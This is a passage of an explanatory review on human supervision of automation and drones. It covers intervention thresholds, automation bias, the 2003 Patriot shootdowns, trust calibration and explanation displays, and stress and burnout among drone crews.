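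The formula also assumes that overruling the machine fixes the problem. If the operator's correction works only half the time, a missed error has to be about 25 times as harmful as a needless intervention before the operator should act on a flag. Taking over also uses time and attention. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) derives a related threshold from the penalties for switching control, though its probability describes how inclined the human is to override. When the human's penalty for taking over is much larger than the machine's penalty for handing over, the threshold is high, and only a highly engaged human should intervene.

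In some systems, the operator should never overrule the machine. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) describes a control-room operator whose sensor signals that a milk container is empty. He can start cleaning it or go and look first. A needless trip costs 750 shekels, and cleaning a container that still holds milk costs 5,040. The sensor is so much more reliable than the operator that he should start cleaning at every alert, even when he suspects it is false. His opinion never changes the outcome, so his share of responsibility in the model is zero.

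A designer who gets this result should ask what the operator is there to do. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposes deciding whether the human or the machine should respond by comparing expected values. The designer estimates how often each would miss a failure or raise a false alarm, combines these rates with the prior chance of failure and the harm each error would cause, and gives the job to whichever has the better expected value.

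### Automation bias and complacency

An operator who has a good way to check the machine's advice may not use it. Automation bias can lead her to act on a wrong recommendation, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. Complacency is the habit of monitoring a machine too little because it usually works.

Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms for automation bias. Accepting a recommendation takes less effort than working out the answer. People may credit the machine with more expertise than it has, which is one way trust leads to over-reliance. They may also make less effort, as they would in a group where each member expects somebody else to check. Explanations of complacency focus on attention, which drifts from a reliable machine to tasks that seem to need it more.

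The two can produce the same error but call for different remedies. If the operator never opened the camera picture, she needs fewer competing tasks or a prompt to look. If she studied the picture and still accepted a label it contradicted, a prompt to look will not help. Investigators could often distinguish these cases with an eye tracker, but not with a log of her button presses.

Researchers disagree about whether complacency is a fault. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed error doesn't prove an operator was complacent, because even one who divides her attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere. Suppose the machine in the earlier example errs once in 10,000 decisions instead of once in 100. When the same check flags a decision, the chance that the machine is wrong is now less than 0.1%, and overruling it is worthwhile only if a missed error is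 more than about 1,250 times as harmful as a needless intervention. An operator who mostly stops checking such a machine to attend to something else may be making good use of her time. To show that she was complacent, a researcher would have to work out how often she should have checked and then find that she checked less often.

This argument is a sound defence of individual operators but a weaker one of their employers, because operators cannot divide their attention sensibly without knowing how often the machine fails and under what conditions. A drone that is right 99.9% of the time over open sea may be right only 80% of the time near a harbour. An operator who has not been told this may divide her attention rationally and still leave the harbour unwatched.

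### Returning to manual control

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned that automating an industrial process may add to the problems with its human operators instead of removing them. Operators usually remain responsible for abnormal conditions, which are the hardest part of the job. Later researchers named a related pattern the "lumberjack effect", after the saying that higher trees fall harder. As a machine does more, routine performance improves and workload falls, but people cope worse when the machine fails.

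Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested this with 204 students in an air traffic control simulation. The students had to prevent conflicts, in which two aircraft pass too close together. For half of the students, the software highlighted all pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided which pairs would conflict. For the other half, the software resolved conflicts by itself. Each student worked through three half-hour scenarios with 30 conflicts in all. The software failed on six conflicts without warning, and the student had to notice and step in.

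Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts that the software had missed, but they did not resolve significantly fewer of them. Students with the less automated version reacted faster but also raised more false alarms. In the simulation, a false alarm only triggered a warning sound, but in a real control room it would mean needless instructions to aircraft.

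Every three minutes the students also rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. When a student's workload rose one point above her own average, her odds of catching the next missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. A one-point rise in fatigue reduced those odds by a factor of 1.40. A one-point rise in trust raised them by a factor of 1.36, perhaps because students who could predict the software also knew where it was likely to fail. Engagement made no difference across the whole group, although the more engaged students reacted faster under the higher automation.

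The results about the students' states are shaky. In an earlier experiment with the same higher level of automation, Griffiths's group found that people slowed down as their trust rose, and that those who were not very tired sped up as their fatigue rose. The new study reproduced neither result. It also linked workload to missed conflicts, which the earlier one had not. Designers shouldn't yet build a system that changes its level of automation whenever an operator reports being tired.

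The delay under higher automation fits the wider literature better, and it probably occurs with unmanned systems too, though its size may differ. The software in this experiment failed on one conflict in five, so the students had good reason to keep watching. At that error rate, a flag from the check described earlier, which catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct outputs, would mean a 67% chance of error instead of 7.5%. Real supervisors may wait weeks for a failure and are likely to be slower to notice it, though they are trained and many have colleagues and alarms to help them.

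Intervening was also unusually easy for the students. They clicked on two aircraft, and the software moved one out of the way. A supervisor who takes over a drone in a gust has to fly it, or at least choose a safe alternative, and she can get that wrong.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot crews were supervising automation that identified targets and could fire at them, although Patriot is a weapon battery with its crew beside it, not an unmanned vehicle. Official investigators examined how the crews supervised this automation.

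On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that a Patriot battery's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent a "friend or foe" query and got no reply, because the Tornado's transponder had a fault that the jet's crew did not know about. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired at the jet.

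The British board of inquiry found many contributory causes. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from around the world, but the board thought they should have reflected the known Iraqi threat. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. They had also not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted "friend or foe" signal that all coalition aircraft used. The army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board concluded that if this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

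The American investigation found no negligence. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. This finding is compatible with the British criticisms because the rules did not require the crew to judge whether the computer was right.

After this incident, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the US Army Research Laboratory's later study of Patriot crews, describes what happened next in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Commanders left the system in automatic mode, in which it fires unless someone stops it, but put the launchers on standby so that nothing could fire until a person returned a launcher to ready. When the system reported an incoming ballistic missile, the officer in charge at the battalion ordered,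 "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant that crews should prepare, but a ready launcher in automatic mode could fire without another order, and the first one available did. Its missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18.

Commanders had in effect added a management-by-consent step to a system built for management by exception, and the officer consented without knowing it. Hawley suggests that he either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush. An army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile in flight, a judgement Hawley attributes to hindsight bias.

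Accounts of this second case differ on whether the operators mistook the jet for a missile. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports the military's finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre did take it for an Iraqi missile. Hawley's later account is that radar interference had created a false track, and that the Patriot missile picked up the F/A-18 while searching for a target that did not exist. If Hawley is right, the operators needed to doubt that the track was real, and studying the jet more closely would not have helped them.

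The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one per 20,000 flights, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, points out that they made up 18% of the 11 engagements by American units. With so few enemy missiles, even a tiny rate of misclassification could account for a large share of the targets engaged.

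An 18% chance of error would not by itself justify holding fire. If ignoring a real missile would kill as many people as shooting down a friendly aircraft, a crew should hold fire only when the chance of error exceeds 50%. But the 18% figure combines two kinds of target with different results. Nine of the ten supposed ballistic missiles engaged were real, while the only supposed anti-radiation missile engaged was the Tornado. One case can't establish a rate, but it suggests that the crew needed to know how reliable each label was. Earlier tests had exposed problems with misclassification, but Hawley found that this information was never included in operator training.

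The crew could also have waited, an option the threshold formula leaves out. They could have used some of that one minute to gather better evidence, at the risk of reacting too late to a real missile. Training gave them little practice in weighing this trade-off. According to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had let some of the skills behind situation awareness atrophy. The army's own board criticised the use of "rote drills" in place of high-level judgement.

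Hawley names automation bias as a cause but warns against blaming the operators for it, because they did what the army had taught them. He had cautioned the army about automatic mode in 1992, so he has some stake in showing that the shootdowns were predictable. But the Defense Science Board's findings support him. It criticized the largely automatic operation and wanted operators to have more oversight and control. Hawley's account of the F/A-18 suggests that an extra human step protects people only if the person taking it knows what the machine will do next. He writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one.

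After the second shootdown, the Air Force went to the other extreme and barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask, so Hawley considers that Patriot was effectively out of the fight. No more missiles came, so the new rule was never tested in an attack.

### When human intervention helps

The best field evidence that people can spot a machine's mistakes comes from a child-maltreatment hotline. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff who screen its calls with the help of a computed risk score. Some of the displayed scores misestimated the risk, and the screeners were less likely to follow the tool in those cases, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The study is more persuasive than a laboratory task because the screeners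 were professionals making real decisions. However, their job differs greatly from supervising a drone, since a screener can consider what the caller said and isn't watching a vehicle move.

For unmanned systems, most of the evidence comes from the simulator trials mentioned earlier, in which intervention helped especially when the planning software was brittle. Wang and Kosowski give vehicle failures, new missions and changes in the weather as examples of what such software handles badly. In these cases the operator has information that the planner lacks. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017) describes a similar division in military teams, where the software may have precise algorithms for a technical problem while the human knows more about political implications and changing objectives. For example, a route planner can find the fastest road through a town but have no information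 about a ceasefire that began there an hour ago.

This advantage disappears when the human has nothing to add, as *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* shows mathematically. In its model, a person always improves the decision if she correctly separates her own new information from what the AI already knows. If she counts the shared information twice, she helps only until the AI is capable enough to do better alone. When their knowledge overlaps heavily, that happens as soon as the AI is more capable than she is. The result is theoretical and covers one kind of human error, but it explains why better software can make a helpful supervisor harmful even if her behaviour doesn't change.

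Operators can do harm by intervening too often. Wang and Kosowski note that people who distrust their software may override most or all of its decisions, which can hurt performance. A human answer can also be plainly wrong, as was the response to the Waymo car's query about the school bus.

Many laws now require human oversight, but *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the research on it as mixed. Some of the more promising results come from narrowing what the human has to decide. In one method the review describes, software produces a short list of plausible answers. If the list has one entry, the machine goes ahead, and if it has several, the human picks from the list. For certain tasks, this made decisions more accurate than letting the human choose freely. It also focuses the human's attention on cases where the machine is unsure, though it doesn't help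 when the machine is confident and wrong.

Explanations can also help if they are short. Barnes and colleagues describe simulated convoy missions in which an operator supervised a ground robot, a drone and a crewed vehicle while watching for threats. A software agent suggested route changes. A brief written reason for each suggestion made operators less likely to follow bad advice, but superfluous information worsened their performance. Anything they read about the route took time away from watching for an ambush.

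Time also limits what her judgement can contribute. For an incoming missile, Barnes and colleagues describe a form of management by exception in which the operator can override the defence system until a critical moment. She can then use any knowledge the system lacks without everyone's survival depending on her reaction speed. The override's value depends on how long she has before the cut-off. If she needs 40 seconds to understand the situation and the system allows her 30, she can't make an informed decision to override it.

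## Trust and reliance

Reliance is an act that can occur without the attitude of trust. For example, an operator who runs out of time lets the machine's choice stand whether or not she trusts it. A log of what operators did is therefore weak evidence of how much they trusted the machine.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be a machine or another person. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman had earlier defined trust as an intention rather than an attitude, the willingness to make oneself vulnerable to someone else's actions. Researchers use both definitions. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) counts 299 citations of Lee and See's paper and 168 of Mayer's.

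*Trust Us* connects the two definitions by treating a person's intention as the result of weighing her attitude against the risk she perceives. The coastguard operator may therefore trust her drone equally on a routine patrol and in a search for a missing child, but intend to accept its "area clear" report only on the patrol.

### Belief, feeling, intention and act

In everyday speech, "she trusts the drone" can mean any of four things:

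- **Belief:** she thinks the drone spots nine swimmers in ten.
- **Feeling:** she is comfortable leaving it alone.
- **Intention:** she plans to accept its next report without replaying the video.
- **Act:** the report arrives and she accepts it.

Lee and See take this sequence from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to actions when circumstances allow. Lee and See use "trust" to mean the attitude, a feeling that is based on beliefs but can differ from them. An operator who knows that her drone rarely fails may still be uneasy the day after a crash. *The Architecture of AI-Trust* (2026), a review of 57 studies, likewise lists cognitive and emotional bases of trust separately.

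The distinction between trust and reliance matters most when an operator relies on a machine she distrusts. Suppose a coastguard operator is supervising two drones, and one starts a thirty-second countdown to a new route around a squall. She believes its route planner is often wrong near the coast, feels uneasy and means to check the route. But the second drone finds something in the water, and the countdown ends before she returns to the first. She has relied on the planner without trusting it or intending to rely on it. The log records an accepted route, and it would be the same if she had trusted the planner completely.

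The operator might instead realise she has no time to find a better route, and decide that a doubtful one is safer than the squall. She now intends to rely on the planner, but she still doesn't trust it. Lee and See name workload, situation awareness and the operator's confidence in her own ability as other influences on reliance.

Under management by consent, the same lack of time can make an operator appear to reject the drone's advice even though she trusts it fully. Lee and See describe a similar case, in which operators trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it. In all of these cases, the operator needs a longer countdown or fewer drones, and better explanations would not help.

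### Calibration, misuse and disuse

Calibration is the match between an operator's trust in a machine and what the machine can do. Too much trust can lead to misuse, in which the operator relies on the machine for something it does badly, while too little can lead to disuse, in which she rejects useful help. Automation bias is one cause of misuse.

Lee and See give examples of too much and too little reliance on automation, both from outside unmanned systems. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for a day or more before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers offered.

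More trust is therefore not always better, and even trust that matches a machine's average reliability can be wrong in particular conditions. The drone in the earlier example is right 99.9% of the time over open sea but only 80% near a harbour. If it makes nine in ten of its decisions over open sea, it is right about 98% of the time overall. An operator who gives it 98% trust everywhere trusts it slightly too little at sea and far too much near the harbour, where most of the errors occur. This operator's trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity, which means that trust follows the particular function and moment. They also describe poor resolution, in which trust changes only a little when the machine's capability changes a lot.

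Trust calibration is hard to measure directly because trust and reliability have no common unit. A rating of five on a seven-point trust scale doesn't correspond to any percentage of correct decisions. Researchers can avoid this problem by mixing good and bad recommendations in a trial and counting how many of each kind participants accept. This measures whether people rely on the system appropriately, which is what designers mostly care about, but it doesn't measure trust.

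### Dependence as a sign of trust

An experiment with 101 college students shows that trust is hard to infer from behaviour. Each student supervised four simulated aircraft for an hour. The two main tasks were counting symbols in an image and deciding whether to authorise a weapon release. Software recommended answers for both tasks and was right 80% of the time. About half the students worked under management by consent and the rest under management by exception. The researchers also varied the number of tasks, from 6 to 14 a minute. Their behavioural measure of trust was dependence, the share of trials in which a student followed the recommendation.

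In theory, busier people should depend on the software more because they have less attention to spare. But dependence hardly changed in the image task, and in the weapon task the busier students followed the software less, by about 0.6 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that overload may have damaged trust, or that students coped by relying on themselves. Students averaged 75.7% accuracy in the weapon task and would probably have done better by accepting every recommendation.

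The index doesn't show which explanation is right, because the researchers did not ask the students how much they trusted the software. Unopened items also make the index harder to interpret. The busier students left more than twice as many items unopened, and when an item was left unopened, the recommendation stood under exception but not under consent. Dependence was slightly higher under exception (75.6% against 72.8%), which may reflect this default as much as any difference in trust.

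The students were also novices with about an hour's training. Lee and See cite a 1996 study by Victor Riley in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted it and relied on it more than students did. Student experiments may therefore underestimate how much professional crews rely on their machines, and they can't show whether the crews' extra trust is deserved.

### A loop between trust and performance

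Trust changes during a mission, and the changes affect how the mission goes. The Collaborative Human-Automation Scheduling (CHAS) model, which Andrew Clare developed at MIT, represents this as a feedback loop. In the version that Wang and Kosowski review, one operator supervises three vehicles searching an area:

1. The operator notices, after a delay, how fast the search is going.
2. She compares this with the speed she expected.
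3. The gap determines how capable she thinks the automation is.
4. Her trust moves towards that perceived capability, again with a delay.
5. If her trust falls, she intervenes more often. This changes both the search speed and her workload, and the loop begins again.

Step 4 follows a simple equation:

change in trust per minute = (perceived capability − trust) ÷ trust change time

Suppose, with invented numbers, that trust and perceived capability both start at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the trust change time is five minutes. The planner then begins to fail, and perceived capability drops to 0.5 and stays there. Trust t minutes after the drop is 0.5 + 0.4 × e^(−t/5), which is about 0.65 after five minutes and 0.55 after ten. In the meantime, the operator's trust exceeds her own estimate of the planner's capability, so she intervenes less than that estimate would justify.

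The model also adjusts the operator's expectations towards the performance she observes. If the search stays slow, she comes to expect a slow search, the gap between expected and observed performance closes, and her trust recovers even though the planner is no better. Real operators may well get used to poor performance, but here that effect is an assumption built into the model.

The equation's assumption that trust is lost and regained with the same delay also looks doubtful. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites earlier findings that bad experiences lower trust more than equally good ones raise it. An operator might then need to see a long run of good performance to regain trust after one failure, and would underuse a repaired drone for longer than CHAS predicts.

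CHAS also assumes that intervening helps until the operator is overloaded. That was reasonable for the simulator behind it, whose planning software was known to be imperfect. In a trial mission, an operator who accepted every plan covered 56% of the search area. Thirty participants who could intervene averaged 62% over 60 missions, and the best group of missions reached 77%. Participants in that group intervened more often and rated the software's plans as less satisfactory than participants in the weakest group did. If satisfaction is a fair stand-in for trust, the better operators were right to trust the planner less.

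*Modeling the Impact of Operator Trust* (Gao, Clare and colleagues) reports a similar pattern in a simulated search-and-rescue task with several robots. Operators took manual control when they lost trust in the planner. Those who rarely took control performed worst, but those who took control most often reported a higher workload and performed no better than those who did so moderately often.

These patterns don't prove that lower trust improves performance, since a skilled operator may both notice more faults and search better. In a later experiment, researchers tried to change trust directly by priming some of the 48 participants, nearly all students, to think well or badly of the planner before they started. The positively primed group rated their trust at 5.5 out of 7 on average, and the negatively primed group at 4.5. Yet both groups, and a third without priming, covered between 62%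 and 64% of the area. The negatively primed group also destroyed more targets by mistake, about 0.5 per mission against 0.1 in each of the other groups. A one-point difference in average trust therefore did not produce the gain in coverage that the loop might suggest, and general suspicion may have done some harm.

Wang and Kosowski rebuilt the model and obtained similar outputs, which confirms that the equations work as described but adds no new evidence about people. They note that the studies they reviewed came essentially from one MIT group, but they still recommend including trust in combat simulations, because leaving it out amounts to assuming that it has no effect. That is a good reason to include trust, though designers should try a wide range of values instead of adopting the ones fitted to students.

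### What predicts trust

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, suggest that trust depends more on the robot than on the person. The most detailed figures come from *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021), by Hancock and colleagues, who updated their own analysis of 2011. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* gives these correlations from it, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

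| Factor | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| Robot's performance | 0.60 |
| Robot's other attributes, such as transparency and predictability | 0.45 |
| Operator's ability | 0.27 |
| Operator's characteristics, such as a general tendency to trust | 0.22 |

A correlation of 0.60 means performance accounts for about 36% of the variation in trust, while one of 0.22 corresponds to about 5%. Performance plausibly matters more, but the size of the difference may partly reflect how researchers design experiments. They can easily compare a robot that works with one that keeps failing, but their volunteers are often students of similar age and education, and a factor that varies little in an experiment can't explain much of the variation in its results.

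Human and environmental factors seem to affect trust in AI in general more than trust in robots. According to *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024), the 2011 analysis found that these factors had minimal influence on trust in robots. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which draws on 65 articles, found that both predict trust in AI. It also found that the AI's performance, reliability and human-like features played a large part.

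More recent work suggests that none of these figures is fixed. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and concluded that resistance to AI depends strongly on context, is changing fast and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. Unlike drone operators, the consumers in these studies can usually stop using a product they dislike.

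Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, combined 40 studies and found that perceived usefulness affects acceptance through trust and attitudes, which predict the intention to use AI. This fits Lee and See's sequence from belief to attitude to intention, but it doesn't cover whether people act on that intention, which is the stage where a thirty-second countdown makes a difference.

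Laboratory studies also tend to neglect the vulnerability that trust involves. McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that researchers often define trust in terms of vulnerability and then overlook it. A student loses nothing that matters to her when her simulated drone crashes, so her trust ratings may reflect how reliable she believes the drone is and little of the feeling that would affect her if lives were at stake.

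The evidence is against choosing operators who are naturally wary of machines. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected only 18.7%. These figures come from one experimental condition, in which the automation's reliability stayed constant. Studies of trust between people have similarly found that trusting people are no more gullible than others and somewhat better at judging who deserves trust. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may adjust better to a machine's actual performance, though they present this as a question for further research.

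### Do explanations improve calibration?

Designers often explain a machine's choices to help operators trust it appropriately. But an explanation may persuade an operator whether or not the choice is right. Suppose a drone makes 100 suggestions, of which 80 are right. These invented figures show how two very different explanations could both appear to succeed:

| | Right suggestions accepted (of 80) | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 20) | Total mistakes |
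|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Persuasive explanation | 76 | 18 | 22 |
| Informative explanation | 70 | 4 | 14 |

Both explanations lead the operator to accept more suggestions and make fewer mistakes overall, but the persuasive one nearly doubles misuse. If accepting a wrong suggestion does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the persuasive explanation raises total harm from 70 units to 94, while the informative one lowers it to 30. A researcher who measures only trust, or only overall accuracy, could therefore recommend the wrong display.

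Much of the evidence for transparency has this weakness. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. Both explanations in the table could produce such a correlation. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) tested a new questionnaire with roughly 900 people and found that greater transparency went with more moral trust (by 0.38 standard deviations), greater acceptance and less anxiety. These results measure how much people trusted the robot and don't show whether it deserved that trust. Trust in the robot's performance also differed by 0.57 standard deviations between English and Italian participants, so a display that produces the right level of trust in one country may not do so in another.

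US Army experiments provide better evidence because they counted misuse and disuse separately. Barnes and colleagues describe three levels of information a display can give: what the software plans to do, why, and what it expects to happen. In a simulated base-defence task, participants chose between two plans for a group of air, ground and naval vehicles. The software always preferred plan A, but other information supported it in only 63% of the 24 scenarios, so always agreeing was a poor strategy. Both misuse and disuse fell when the display included the software's reasoning, with or without its predictions. Trust ratings rose when it included all three levels. The extra information didn't increase workload or slow people down.

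In a follow-up experiment, showing participants how uncertain the software was helped them choose correctly more often, especially when they needed to reject plan A, but did not significantly raise their trust ratings. This is good evidence that a display can improve reliance without making people trust the machine more. In preliminary results from a separate project, people who understood the basis of a robot's decisions misused it less and were more willing to use a low-ability robot where appropriate.

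The benefit doesn't carry over to every task. In experiments with a small robot that accompanied an infantry squad, showing uncertainty gave no clear advantage. In the convoy experiments described earlier, superfluous information worsened performance. All these experiments took place in simulators about a decade ago, and the army laboratory that developed the three levels also tested them.

On balance, explanations can improve calibration when they help the operator tell a good suggestion from a bad one, even if they don't reveal how the software works. In the base-defence project, operators couldn't see the planner's internal processing, but they could compare the fuel and time each option would need. A warning that the harbour chart is out of date would help the coastguard operator more than a general account of route planning, because she would know which routes to doubt, but she has to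 be able to read it before the countdown ends.

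## Feeling: stress, trauma and moral distress

Affect, or feeling, ranges from brief alarm to a low mood that lasts for months. The day after a crash, an operator may trust her drone less than its record justifies, sleep badly, lose her temper or watch the next flight more closely than usual.

Suppose the coastguard operator watches a swimmer drown while her drone is still two minutes away. Her pounding heart is a sign of momentary stress, the strain people feel when a situation may be more than they can cope with, which usually fades once the situation ends. Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a lasting condition that can follow exposure to death or serious injury. She might have it if, for more than a month, she kept reliving the drowning, avoided reminders of it and stayed on edge, badly enough to disrupt her work or home life.

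She might have none of those symptoms and still be unable to forgive herself for searching the wrong bay first. That would be moral injury, lasting distress from doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates one's moral beliefs. Burnout needs no single event and builds up over months of work as exhaustion, cynicism about the job and growing doubt that one does it well. After three years of night shifts, for example, she may no longer care much about the people she is searching for.

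These conditions overlap. *Eye in the sky* (Wallace and Costello, 2017), a review of research on drone crews' mental health, notes that moral injury is hard to separate from PTSD and depression, and that researchers had not yet validated it as a separate condition. The distinctions are still useful to commanders and employers, because a week's leave may relieve exhaustion but won't resolve guilt.

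### Distraction and signal

Feelings affect supervision in two ways. They can distract an operator, as when she goes over an argument with her boss and misses a low-battery warning. They can also signal that something matters. An operator who feels a jolt at a flash of orange in the water is probably more likely to look again than one who feels nothing.

A strong feeling is a poor guide to how likely an error is, though. If a drone crashes at another station, the coastguard operator may become more afraid of missing an error by her own drone. Unless the two drones share a fault, hers is no more likely to be wrong than before. If fear leads her to override it more often, she will mostly be overriding correct decisions.

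### An experiment with overload and criticism

In *Metacognition, Hardiness, and Grit as Resilience Factors in Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Matthews, Panganiban and colleagues (2019) separated two sources of stress that often occur together at work, having too much to do and being told that one is doing it badly. The participants were 68 students at the University of Central Florida, aged 19 on average. The researchers excluded anyone with current or recent treatment for an emotional disorder. Each student sent simulated drones to targets on a map, set waypoints to steer them around moving danger zones, and searched a camera picture for an object such as a yellow car.

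In the control trials, the student had two drones. In the high-demand trial, the student had six, with more targets and danger zones and less time to reach each target. In the criticism trial, the student again had two drones, but a message appeared every 30 seconds. About two-thirds of the messages were negative, such as "You are not meeting expectations", and the rest were neutral. All the messages followed a script, regardless of how well the student was doing. Every student completed both ten-minute stressful trials, with a five-minute control trial before each one.

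Overload and criticism both raised distress and workload, and overload raised them more. Task engagement, meaning energy, interest and motivation directed at the task, rose slightly under overload and fell under criticism. Criticism did not raise the students' average worry, although the researchers had expected it to.

With six drones, students reached 57% of the targets they had assigned, compared with 77% in the matching control trial. When criticized, they reached 77%, compared with 70% in the control trial for that condition, but found the object slightly less often (85% against 87%). Ten minutes of undeserved criticism made students feel worse and care less, but did little measurable harm to their work.

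Before the trials, the students had filled in questionnaires about their personalities. One measured anxious thoughts. Another measured hardiness, which combines commitment, a sense of control and a liking for challenge. The third measured grit, the tendency to persist through setbacks. The researchers then correlated these traits with how much more distress or worry each student reported than the control trial predicted. An asterisk marks the statistically significant results:

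| Trait | Distress under criticism | Distress under overload | Worry under criticism | Worry under overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious thoughts | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.28* | 0.11 |
| Hardiness | −0.39* | −0.25* | −0.34* | 0.09 |
| Grit | −0.16 | −0.35* | 0.03 | 0.16 |

Grittier students were less distressed by overload, and students prone to anxious thoughts worried more under criticism. Students' reactions to the two stressors were only weakly correlated (0.08 to 0.18), so an air force that selected recruits by overloading them might learn little about who would cope with a harsh instructor.

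The differences between traits are uncertain. With only 68 students, the gap between 0.28 and 0.11 could easily be due to chance, as could the gap between −0.35 and −0.16. The researchers computed more than a hundred such correlations, including those with brain activity, and they acknowledge the risk of chance findings. Even the largest correlation in the table accounts for only about 15% of the variation in distress.

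Some people worry about their own worrying, which psychologists call meta-worry. Under criticism, students low in meta-worry set more waypoints the more worried they were, which suggests that they tried harder, while students high in meta-worry set fewer the more worried they were. Oxygen levels at the front of the brain followed the same pattern. Worry may therefore lead some operators to take more care and distract others. But neither worry nor meta-worry predicted how many targets students reached or how many objects they found, so this is evidence about effort, not the quality of supervision.

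Trained operators might react less strongly than these students because they have practice and have passed military selection. They might also react more strongly, because a real operator can kill somebody and a real reprimand can damage a career. The students' stress lasted ten minutes, while drone crews work rotating shifts for years. The task also didn't require anyone to catch a mistake by the drones' software, so the experiment can't show whether a distressed supervisor would miss one.

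### Exhaustion among drone crews

Most of the evidence on working operators comes from the US Air Force's Predator and Reaper crews, who fly large, often armed drones overseas by satellite link from bases in the United States. Each crew has a pilot, a sensor operator who controls the camera, and a mission intelligence coordinator. Because several people attend to one aircraft, their experience is better evidence about watching and killing from a distance than about supervising autonomous systems.

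*An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force drone operators* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier survey of 296 crew members, which found high exhaustion in 14 to 26% and high cynicism in 7 to 17%. The survey counted these feelings as "high" if they occurred on at least one day a week, which is a fairly low threshold.

Later surveys measured distress more broadly, with 45 questions on topics such as mood, relationships and quality of life. In 2010, about 20% of drone crew members reported high distress, compared with 11% of airmen in non-combat jobs. Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues repeated the survey in 2012 and found that the figure for drone crews had fallen to 10.7% (*Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder*, 2014).

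The fall may have causes other than an easier job. Researchers handed out the first survey on paper at the bases and ran the second online. The share of respondents who had spent more than two years in their posting also fell, from 64% in 2010 to 42% in 2012, and crews with long postings tend to report more symptoms. Better care may also have helped. Wallace and Costello report that the Air Force responded to the 2010 results by placing psychologists with high-level security clearances in drone units.

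In both surveys, crews named working conditions as their main sources of stress. In 2012, the top ones were too few staff, extra duties, rotating shifts and long hours. According to Wallace and Costello, an early Air Force study found more exhaustion and cynicism among crews of unarmed surveillance drones than among crews of armed ones, which suggests that killing is not the main cause of burnout. But the crews of unarmed drones also reported more stress from hours, shifts and commuting, so the comparison doesn't show that using weapons is harmless.

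Israeli operators reported fewer problems. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables to the presence of stress* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016) used questionnaires to assess 41 of them and found no clinical PTSD. Nine had mild depression and 11 scored above the cut-off for anxiety. Operators with more than three years in the job averaged 5.7 on a depression scale of 0 to 63, and newer ones averaged 2.6. Both averages are within the normal range of 0 to 8.

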